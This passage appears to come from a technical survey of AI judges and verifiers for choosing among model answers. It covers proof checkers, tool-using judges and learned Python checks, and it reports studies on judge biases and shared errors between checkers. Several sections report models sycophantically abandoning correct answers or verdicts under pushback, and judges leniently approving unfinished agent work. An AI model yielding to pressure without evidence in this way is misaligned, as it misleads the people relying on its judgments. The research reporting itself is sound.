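Each of these steps can fail. If a rewrite uses the wrong name, the search will be about the wrong person. Web pages can be out of date or repeat one another's errors, and a true claim about an obscure subject may have no page supporting it. In this system, the model's reading of the search results was the only check on their quality.

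### Checking a formal proof

A proof checker needs the question and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A person or a model first writes the question as a formal statement, and a model then writes a proof of it. The checker verifies that every step follows from the ones before. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, however unreliable the model that wrote the proof. One accepted proof among a thousand candidates is therefore enough, without a vote.

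The checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the question. Suppose the question asks for a proof that x + 1/x is at least 2 for every positive number x. A model translating it into Lean might declare x a natural number, which restricts x to whole numbers. Lean also rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so 1/2 becomes 0. The formal statement is still true, because the sum is 2 when x is 1 or 2 and equals x for every larger number. The checker will accept a valid proof of this statement, but the proof doesn't cover values such as x = 0.5.

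Benchmarks such as miniF2F avoid this problem by supplying the formal statements. For a new question, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original wording. A rejected proof is also weak evidence against the candidate's informal argument, since the translation may have introduced the error.

### Judges with and without tools

Findeis and colleagues tested their tools on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Their system selected tools that suited the answers, ran them, and had a model use the results to choose the better one. If no tool seemed useful, the system returned an ordinary judge's choice. One ordinary judge used a short prompt, and another used the longer ArenaHard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer before comparing the pair.

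| Pairs | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programs | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |

On factual answers, a better prompt without tools gained 15 points, and the system with tools gained only two more. The tool system used its own prompt for the final choice, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The system returned the ordinary judge's choice for at most 2.2% of the pairs in its target areas, which explains why its scores hardly depended on which judge it started from.

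The tool system's large gains on programs partly reflect weak baselines, since every ordinary judge scored below 50%, worse than a coin flip. Each of the 310 pairs contained a correct solution supplied with the problem and a failing program by GPT-4, and the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's program. The tool system beat a coin flip by about 22 points, and the rest of its gain came from removing that preference. When one model writes all the candidates, style is less likely to mislead a judge, so tools may add less.

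Tools did not always help. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, the tool system chose the better answer only about 56% of the time, and the ArenaHard prompt without tools did better. The tool system did better than that prompt on another mathematics set, RewardMATH, and tools also helped with short factual answers and simple mathematics. On easy programming tasks, where the GPT-4 judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points, perhaps because of errors in running the code.

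On chat and safety questions, which the tools were not meant for, accuracy fell by less than two points. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 errors on these questions. In nine, the system picked the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was a refusal to help. In 18, the judge chose wrongly both with and without tools. The study did not include a majority vote, and the tool system used more computation than the ordinary judges.

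Comparisons between different judges also give mixed results. You et al. collected scores for several small trained judges. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors, a judge that runs code scored 83.7%, and the best judge without tools scored 73.9%. On JudgeBench, a judge that runs code scored 66.7%, and the best judge without tools scored 67.7%. These judges differ in their training as well as their tools, and many of the answer pairs may not require outside evidence to judge.

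Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Beyond Output Correctness*, using the same judge with and without web search. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored a model's reasoning about a coding task. With search, it could look up technical claims, such as how a library function behaves. The table shows the probability that the judge scores sound reasoning higher than unsound reasoning. Guessing would give 0.5.

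| Task | Examples | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 230 | 0.647 | 0.691 |
| Fixing real software | 111 | 0.481 | 0.640 |
| Summarizing code | 139 | 0.631 | 0.709 |
| Finding bugs | 252 | 0.672 | 0.718 |

Search helped on all four tasks. The largest gain is the least certain because only 21 of the 111 examples had sound reasoning, which makes the standard error of each score roughly 0.07.

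These scores compare reasoning about different problems, so they don't show how much search would help in choosing among candidates for the same problem. Reasoning can also be sound when the final answer is wrong, or the reverse. On bug-finding, the score with search fell from 0.718 to 0.641 when Li and colleagues used it to predict whether the final answer was right. Their judge is also an old, small model, and a current one may need to look up fewer facts.

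### Python checks learned from labelled answers

For tasks with no ready-made test, a developer may still have answers labelled right or wrong. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had a model write short Python functions to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Each function checks one property, such as whether the final answer agrees with the steps before it.

A model first proposes several sets of functions, and software measures how well each set reproduces the labels. A critic then reads examples that a set classified wrongly and suggests changes, and another call writes up to three revised sets. The system repeats this 20 times. At each round, it revises the set with the highest value of

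F1 + α√(ln(1 + T)/(1 + t)) − βm + γf,

where T is the total number of revisions so far, t is the number of times the system has revised this set, and m is the number of functions in it. The value of f is 1 if the set classifies more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones properly, and 0 otherwise. The weights α, β and γ control how much the search favours neglected sets, small sets and balanced ones. The final sets had between one and six functions.

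With GPT-5.4 writing the functions, the search produced these F1 scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1's answers, before and after the search | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 |

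The gains on GPT-4.1's answers overstate how well the functions work, because the same labelled answers guided the search. The second column, a better test, shows that most but not all of the checks carry over to another model. But both columns use the same benchmark questions, so neither shows how the checks would do on new ones.

The functions also depend more on models than ordinary tests do, because a model first extracts the values they check and may extract them wrongly. The rules forbid the functions from running other code, so on LiveCodeBench they inspect a program without executing it.

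Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then let GPT-4.1 call the functions on a draft before giving its final answer. Accuracy rose by 17.0 points on IFBench, 6.6 on AIME (four more questions out of 60), 3.9 on LiveCodeBench and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench. IFBench probably gained most because short functions can directly test many of its instructions. The model used the checks to revise one answer, not to choose among several, and the experiment did not include a comparison with a vote that used as many tokens.

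### When many different answers are valid

A vote works poorly when a question has several right answers, because those answers split the votes. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, studied this with questions about cause and effect.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate from patient records how a drug affects recovery. Age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, so the researcher has to adjust for it. The drug works by changing blood pressure, and diet affects recovery but not who takes the drug. If the researcher asks a model for one suitable set of variables to adjust for, "age" and "age and diet" are both valid answers. "Blood pressure" is wrong because adjusting for it removes the effect the researcher wants to measure. If three of eight candidates answer "blood pressure", two answer "age", two answer "age and diet" and one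 answers "nothing", the vote selects "blood pressure", although half the candidates are right.

More candidates make this worse. Suppose 60% of replies are valid but split evenly among four answers, and the other 40% give the same invalid answer. Each valid answer then trails the invalid one by 25 percentage points. In general, if an invalid answer leads each of m valid answers by at least δ, the chance that a vote over K replies picks a valid one is at most

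m × exp(−Kδ²/2).

With m = 4, δ = 0.25 and 200 replies, that is less than 1%. A perfect checker needs only one valid candidate, and the probability that eight replies would include at least one is above 99.9%.

Fixed rules about the causal graph determine whether an answer is valid, so software can check it. Vaidya and colleagues built a checker called CALVER to do this. Each candidate fills in a form with six parts, including the graph, the proposed set of variables and the final answer. CALVER checks each part and selects the candidate with the most passes, choosing the earliest if there is a tie. The researchers compared it with other selectors on 1,111 stored pools of up to eight candidates each, drawn from 126 problems.

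| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 24.8% |
| CALVER without the validity check | 23.5% |
| Language-model judge | 27.4% |
| Trained reward model | 30.5% |
| Majority vote | 30.9% |
| CALVER | 42.1% |
| Oracle ceiling | 51.8% |

CALVER recovered about 54% of the vote's selection gap. Without the validity check, it did no better than taking the first candidate, so the gain didn't come from favouring tidy forms. But the benchmark graded answers with the same validity test that CALVER used, and a selector that applied only that test to the final answers could have reached the ceiling. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much voting loses here than of how good the checker is.

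CALVER's advantage over the vote does not come from extra computation. Scoring eight candidates added about 7% to the computation used to generate them. With a model trained to fill in the form, CALVER scored 38.1% using four candidates, while the vote scored 32.5% using 32 candidates.

On a separate pool of 498 harder items, even a 72-billion-parameter judge beat the vote by only two items, 8.6% to 8.2%. A 12-billion-parameter judge scored 6.0%, and it gave its top score to 78% of the candidates, so it hardly distinguished between them. The ceiling on that pool was only 23.1%, and Vaidya and colleagues did not compare the judges with CALVER there. Both judges were models from 2024, and a current model might do much better, especially if it could write and run the graph test itself.

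Other experiments by the same researchers used one test to check candidates and another to grade them. In some, the model had to work out the causal graph from a text, and the checker tested each candidate answer against that candidate's own graph. In others, the model solved puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the checker tested each candidate solution against that candidate's own translation of the clues.

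| Task | Vote | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Text states each causal link | 50.8% | 75.0% |
| Text describes how the causes work | 31.3% | 45.5% |
| Text tells a story with distracting details | 33.3% | 50.9% |
| Puzzle with three people | 50% | 77% |
| Puzzle with five people | 22% | 38% |

These results are stronger evidence, because a candidate could now pass the check and still be wrong because it mistranslated the text. The checker helped even when candidates rarely got the whole graph right, since an error in one link often doesn't affect the answer. However, the texts may be easier than ordinary ones, because the researchers kept only those from which a program could recover the original graph.

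The gain was smaller on yes-or-no questions about whether an effect exceeded a threshold, where answers could not split so easily. The checker scored 79.9% on these questions, and the vote scored 77.0%.

Software that can check an answer can sometimes also find one. Vaidya and colleagues tried extracting a single graph from the candidates and solving the question exactly. On 153 cases with explicitly stated links, this method scored 92.8%, versus 83.7% for checking each candidate. On stories, the two methods were about equal, at 83.7% and 85.6%. Choosing among candidates is therefore most useful when no single translation of the question is reliable.

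### Requiring evidence to overrule a vote

A tool can also limit when a judge may overrule the majority. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They treated an answer as supported if its exact wording appeared in the passages, and applied three rules:

- Keep the majority answer by default.
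- If the majority answer has no support and the judge's choice does, use the judge's choice.
- If neither has support but a newly derived answer does, use the new answer.

After fixing the rules, they tried them on 30 new questions with four candidates each. They also ran larger tests, including one on GSM8K.

| Method | HotpotQA, 30 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | GSM8K, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
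| First candidate | 13.3% | 15.3% | 55.4% |
| Majority vote | 20.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |
| Judge free to choose | 10.0% | 15.7% | 56.8% |
| Judge restricted by evidence | 26.7% | 17.3% | 58.2% |

On the 30 questions, the free judge got three right, the majority vote six and the restricted judge eight. This result is striking but very uncertain, and the restricted judge's two-question lead over the vote could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues stress that the restricted judge never replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one, but only six majority answers were correct.

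The paper attributes the improvement to limiting the judge's authority. But the rules led to an answer other than the majority's on eight of the 30 questions. Four of those eight answers were newly derived rather than chosen from the pool. Each took another model call to derive, so the restricted judge also had extra help.

The same problem affects the GSM8K result. The judge model worked out its own numerical answer, and the system used that answer whenever software could read it, except on the 352 questions where all the candidates agreed. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and the generator had 3 billion parameters, so the gain may come from letting a stronger model solve the problem. Having the judge model answer all 500 questions itself would test this. On the larger HotpotQA set, the restricted judge beat the vote by six questions, which is unlikely to be chance but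 is a small gain.

Looking for an answer's exact wording in a passage is also a crude way to test whether the passage supports it. The test rejects correct paraphrases and accepts any answer that happens to appear in the text. If the question asks for the capital of Qatar, a passage that mentions flights from Dubai would count as support for "Dubai".

### Writing a new candidate from the evidence

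When every candidate is wrong, no selector can find a correct answer, but the evidence against the candidates may help a model write one. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, tested a method that does this in four steps:

1. A judge scores each candidate on several required conditions, using evidence such as compiler errors and the results of tests supplied with the problem, and multiplies the scores.
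2. If the highest product is below 0.5, or at least three judgments remain unresolved, a model writes three new candidates. It repairs the best candidate, repairs the runner-up and solves the problem again with a new approach.
3. Software discards new programs that don't compile, fail a supplied test or duplicate an earlier candidate.
4. The judge chooses between the original winner and the remaining new candidates.

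Multiplying the scores makes repairs more likely, because the product can be low even when each score is fairly high. For example, a candidate that scores 0.75 on each of three conditions has a product of only 0.42.

On 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, each with five initial programs, the results were:

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with no correct initial program | 117 | 215 |
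| Solved by a new program | 18 | 7 |
| Problems with a correct initial program | 938 | 840 |
| Final program wrong anyway | 18 | 8 |
| Total correct, with new programs | 938 | 839 |
| Total correct, choosing among the initial five | 924 | 829 |

The last row uses the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues, which only ranks the existing programs. Gemma's gain of 14 problems came entirely from new programs. It solved 18 problems that had no correct initial program, but solved four fewer of those where the pool contained both correct and incorrect ones. Its final total equals the oracle ceiling only by coincidence, because it also failed on 18 problems that it could have solved by selecting an existing program.

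Across eight benchmarks and two models, the method beat that ranking in nine of sixteen comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. Its largest gain, four points, was for Qwen on GPQA, where software could check only the form of the answers, so evidence from tools can't explain all of the improvement.

The new candidates could also use up to 8,192 tokens, while the initial replies were limited to 4,096. Some problems may have needed only a longer reply or another attempt, rather than feedback. Drawing three more samples without feedback, at the higher limit, would show how many of the 25 recovered problems depended on it.

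## Sycophancy and other biases in judges

A critic can help only if its objections can change the judge's verdict, but some judges change their verdicts for bad reasons. A judge is sycophantic when it changes a verdict because of who objects, how they phrase the objection or how often they repeat it, without better evidence. For example, a judge should withdraw its approval of a program if a critic names a bug and the judge finds it in the code, but it is sycophantic to withdraw approval only because "three reviewers disagree".

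### Why a flip rate is not enough

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by the flip rate, the share of verdicts a judge changes after an objection. This rate counts both good and bad changes. Suppose a judge starts with 70 right verdicts and 30 wrong ones, and someone objects to all 100. If the judge changes a fifth of its verdicts at random, it will change, on average, 14 right verdicts and 6 wrong ones.

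| Outcome | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, changed to wrong | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong, changed to right | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Right, held | 54 | 66 | 56 |
| Wrong, held | 26 | 14 | 24 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Right at the end | 58 | 82 | 62 |

All three judges have the same flip rate, but A gets much worse and B much better. Most of C's changes are also for the worse, but only because it had more right verdicts to lose. A judge that never changed a verdict would have a flip rate of zero and keep all 30 of its errors.

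Even the four counts don't show why a judge changed its verdict, since models sometimes change their answers when nobody has objected. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this with about 760,000 replayed conversations and eleven recent models. They matched each replay containing a question, an answer and one line of pushback with a replay that left out the pushback. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback.

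Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when a user challenged its arithmetic, while Haiku usually gave way without recalculating. Under four of the six polite challenges, Sonnet's share of replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. When a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, 98% of Haiku's replies without visible working switched to it, and Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. These models were defending their own answers, not judging someone else's, but a judge's flip rate could also fail to show whether it rechecked the answer or gave way without checking.

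### The same argument as a follow-up or side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether the way an objection is presented changes its effect on a model. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The researchers paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model, so that its own answer was right in about half the pairs. In one condition, the model received the conflicting answer and its reasoning as a follow-up message from a user. In the other, it saw both answers together in a single new prompt and was asked to pick the more accurate one.

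The table shows averages across the eight models. The last two columns are calculated from those averages, for sets in which 50% or 80% of the first answers were right and every answer was challenged.

| How the conflicting answer arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy, starting from 50% | Final accuracy, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
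| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% | 57% |
| Follow-up with half the reasoning | 34% | 52% | 59% | 63% |
| Follow-up with the answer only | 16% | 32% | 58% | 73% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 61% | 59% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 59% | 38% |

All eight models except GPT-4o mini gave in more often to the follow-up than to the same argument shown side by side. More reasoning also made the follow-up more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. Models gave up 45% of their right answers after a full wrong argument and 16% after a bare wrong answer. Yet a blunt "The answer should be C", with no reasoning, was the most persuasive.

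Models did respond to the quality of an argument. In a sample of 319 pairs, another model rated the rebuttal's reasoning slightly higher than the original's when the rebuttal succeeded and clearly lower when it failed.

When half the first answers were right, side-by-side presentation improved final accuracy by less than two percentage points over the full follow-up. If 80% of the first answers had been right and the same rates applied, the advantage would have been about nine points. In that case, challenging every answer would have lowered accuracy however the challenge was presented. This is a reason to let a critic agree with an answer instead of requiring it to object every time.

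Kim and Khashabi recommend moving a disagreement to a new session and presenting it as an evaluation. This suggests giving the judge the candidate and the critique together in a fresh prompt, before it has reached a verdict. The critique should name a specific fault that the judge can check, and leave out claims of authority and confident phrases such as "this is clearly wrong". Applying the recommendation to critiques is an inference, because the experiment compared rival answers to a question, not critiques of a candidate. A new prompt also won't help if the judge repeats the critique without checking it.

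### Verdicts under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (Meta, August 2026) tested nine recent models as judges on 14 tasks, including deciding whether a reply was safe, whether a text was toxic and whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers recorded each judge's first verdict and then tried to change it in three ways.

They began with changes that should not matter, such as repeating the request, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments. On average, these changed only 2% to 9% of a judge's verdicts. They then challenged the verdict once, and finally challenged it for ten turns. On tasks with a five-point scale, they usually counted a change only if the score moved by at least two points.

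| Challenge | Two-way verdicts changed, after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Five-point scores changed, after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| A counterargument credited to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three invented reviewers who all disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
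| Another model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Crediting the counterargument to an expert added only about two points to its effect on two-way verdicts. The three invented reviewers had a much larger effect, but they also supplied three arguments instead of one, so the difference could come from their agreement, the extra arguments, or both.

The paper's headline figure for the adapting model is 62% to 91%, depending on the task, which is higher than the table's figure. In the headline figure, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded. Against one persuader, judges changed about half their verdicts by the tenth turn.

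Repeating a judge's call is a poor test for sycophancy, because a judge that gives the same verdict when asked again can still change it under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine judges under harmless changes, with 2% of its verdicts changing, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

On the tasks with an answer key, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were for the worse, as were 70% with the adapting persuader. The pressure therefore lowered accuracy overall. This doesn't show that judges gave up right verdicts more easily than wrong ones, because a judge that starts out right 60% of the time and changes verdicts at random would also make 60% of its changes for the worse, like Judge C above.

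The researchers chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the adapting persuader was about as successful as before. None of the tasks involved checking mathematics or code, where a judge can test an objection for itself. Most judges also give one verdict and never receive a reply, so the results matter most for systems that let a generator or critic keep arguing.

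The more the nine judges disagreed about an item before any pressure, the more likely their verdicts on it were to change later. This disagreement was the most useful warning sign. A system could collect a few independent verdicts to find such items, then check them with a tool instead of prompting further argument.

### Agreeable debaters and agreeable judges

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy between models in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. Two or three copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with or without a judge. The researchers looked at questions on which the debaters initially disagreed and at least one was right. They counted a "disagreement collapse" if the debaters did not all end on the right answer or, with a judge, if the judge chose a wrong one.

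Pairs of debaters failed on 55% to 86% of these questions without a judge and on 36% to 46% with one. Part of the difference comes from how failure is defined, because two debaters who still disagree count as a failure, while a judge has to choose. When two debaters disagree and one is right, choosing one of their first answers at random fails 50% of the time, so a judge's failure rate is also less impressive than it looks.

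Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored the transcripts for how much each participant echoed the others without reasoning independently. Debaters with higher scores abandoned right answers more often (a correlation of 0.90), and judges with higher scores chose wrong answers more often (0.64). The debaters' correlation may partly reflect overlap between the two measures, because a debater who abandons a right answer to match the others is also likely to score high for echoing.

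Yao and colleagues then used eight system prompts to make participants more or less agreeable, from a "troublemaker" told to disagree readily to a "peacemaker" told to put harmony above accuracy. On a test of everyday knowledge, pairs of Qwen debaters scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. One Qwen model answering alone scored 85.5%, higher than any pair. Changing the judge's prompt in the same way made little difference. Telling a judge to be more independent therefore seems less promising than changing what it reads.

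### Position

Sycophancy arises only in response to an objection, but other biases can affect a judge the first time it reads the candidates. The best known is position bias, in which the order of two answers influences which one the judge chooses. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 newspaper articles and four models judge the summaries in pairs. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the result in 24% to 53% of pairs.

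The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight settings, judges leaned towards the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-placed summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second-placed summary in both orders for 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models when the two answers were identical and the judge could declare a tie. The two results are compatible, because a judge that must choose between two similar summaries may have little besides position to base its choice on.

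The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the cost, and it doesn't by itself make the judge more accurate. Suppose a judge picks the right answer in both orders for 70 pairs out of 100, the wrong answer in both orders for 10, and changes its choice with the order for the other 20:

| Method | Expected right choices |
|---|---|
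| One call, in a random order | 80 |
| Both orders, with disagreements counted as wrong | 70 |
| Both orders, with disagreements settled by coin flip | 80 |
| Both orders, with disagreements settled by a method that is right 65% of the time | 83 |

The second call is useful because it identifies the 20 unreliable comparisons, which the system can then settle by a vote, a tool check or a better judge. Soumik tested swapping the order without that further step, declaring a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better, this lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11 points. On ordinary chatbot answers, where human raters sometimes declared ties too, it raised agreement with them by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

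Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them analyse each summary before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreements between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges called 51% to 67% of comparisons equal in both orders and chose the same summary both times in only 9% to 29%, which makes them of little use for selection. Without human ratings, the experiment also can't show whether the more consistent verdicts were more accurate.

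Scoring candidates one at a time prevents a judge from favoring a candidate because of its position among the others, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores can also influence a judge. Averaging the scores over several orders reduces this effect but requires more calls.

### Length

Zarei and colleagues also found that the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more of the article. Soumik tried to separate length from content with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The score below is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

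| Judge | Preference for the padded answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 |
| GPT-4o | −4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may be less affected. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on chatbot answers and measured a length bias of at most about 0.01 in each, though it used a different method.

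One remedy is to make all the candidates about the same length. Zarei and colleagues set a target of 10% of the article's length, had software count the words, and sent each summary back for revision until it came within a tenth of the target. The longer summary then won 57% of the time. This requires extra generation, and the revisions may change the content, especially in a proof or a program, where cutting text could remove a necessary step. For selection, it may be safer to tell the judge to ignore length and then test it on padded copies of the same answer.

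### Formatting and a model's own style

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human raters chose it 57% of the time on average. Having the judge reason step by step reduced the bias but did not remove it. Software can strip most formatting before judging using very little compute, although it has to leave code and equations intact.

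Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It matters most when a pool contains answers from several models, one of which is also the judge. If one model wrote the whole pool, self-preference can't favour one author over another, though it may make the judge accept all the answers too readily.

Some apparent self-preference is just poor judging, because a model that can't solve a problem may favour a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recalculated the bias with a corrected baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, the bias fell from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. The remaining 4.4% could be due to chance.

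Removing the authors' names is easy, but a model can often recognize its own writing without them. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that the preference came back when they removed more of the differences in style. The judge may then be responding to the content, including mistakes it would make itself, which rewording can't hide. Synonyms can also change the meaning of a technical answer, because words such as "group" and "field" have exact meanings in mathematics.

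### Generous scoring and harsh critics

Many judges accept attempts they should reject. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers and found about three wrongly accepted attempts for every wrongly rejected one. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as a success.

Scoring candidates too generously can leave their ranking unchanged, so it does the most harm when a system has to decide whether any candidate is good enough to report.

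The obvious remedy is a stricter prompt, but this can exchange one kind of error for another. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), moving from a basic prompt to a long, detailed one reduced the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many candidates are right, as in this invented example:

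| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors if 80 of 100 answers are right | Errors if 20 of 100 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 12 | 33 |
| Strict | 80% | 20% | 20 | 20 |

A strict judge suits hard questions, on which most candidates are wrong. On easy questions it rejects too many good answers.

Strict instructions can also make a weak judge less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), telling the small model Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy by 11.9 points when it had room for long reasoning, because it abandoned correct verdicts as it reasoned. The effect was close to zero when it had to answer at once. The study's best judges hardly changed with any of the six personas tested.

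Worked examples may be a better remedy for capable judges. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on edited charts and added four examples to the prompt. With the examples, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 84.3% of faulty charts, up from 64.0%, and GPT-5.2 rejected 82.5%, up from 69.6%. One of the weaker judges did not improve. These figures cover only faulty charts, so they don't show whether the judges also rejected more good ones.

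A harsh critic can have the same effect as a strict prompt. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges of AI agents' work by adding a false hint that the agent had done badly or well. The table shows how often the hint turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Tasks | False hint of failure | False hint of success |
|---|---|---|
| Database work | 61% | 34% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
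| Online research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

In four of the five sets, the judges were more easily led to reject good work than to approve bad work. The exception was SWE-Bench Verified, where most attempts had passed. A critic told to always object hints that every candidate failed, so its objections should count only when the judge can confirm the fault.

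## Errors that judges, critics and generators share

A second checker helps only where it is right and the first is wrong. Two fairly accurate checkers can still be a poor safeguard together if they misjudge the same answers, because they then agree and there is no sign of a problem.

### When two checkers accept the same wrong answer

Suppose one checker accepts a share p₁ of wrong answers and another accepts a share p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

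p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap that comes from failing on the same items. For two checkers that each accept 20% of wrong answers, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Wrong answers both accept | Share of the first checker's false endorsements that the second catches |
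|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Overlapping errors do the most damage on hard questions, where most candidates are wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are wrong and both checkers accept 18 of the 20 correct ones. If the checkers' errors are independent, both also accept about three wrong candidates, which make up 15% of the candidates accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about ten wrong candidates, or 35%.

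A more accurate second checker can help as much as a more independent one. If the second checker accepts 10% of wrong answers instead of 20%, and the correlation between the two checkers' errors stays at 0.5, then 8% of wrong answers pass both checkers. Halving the correlation while leaving the second checker's error rate at 20% gives the same result.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often the wrong answers match, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

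| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Accurate models had the most similar errors. By the study's regression estimates, two Helm models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Sharing a developer added about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing an architecture added another 8. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the similarity, because two good models that correctly answer a mislabelled question count as sharing an error.

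Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The grading model overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was incorrect. A judge that reads a candidate's reasoning may do better, but one that mostly solves the question again will have much the same problem.

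Judges with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. They took each model's most confident errors on seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated, and compared them with the verdicts of three ordinary language-model judges on the same items. The judges gave the same wrong verdict on 96.0% of these Jev errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

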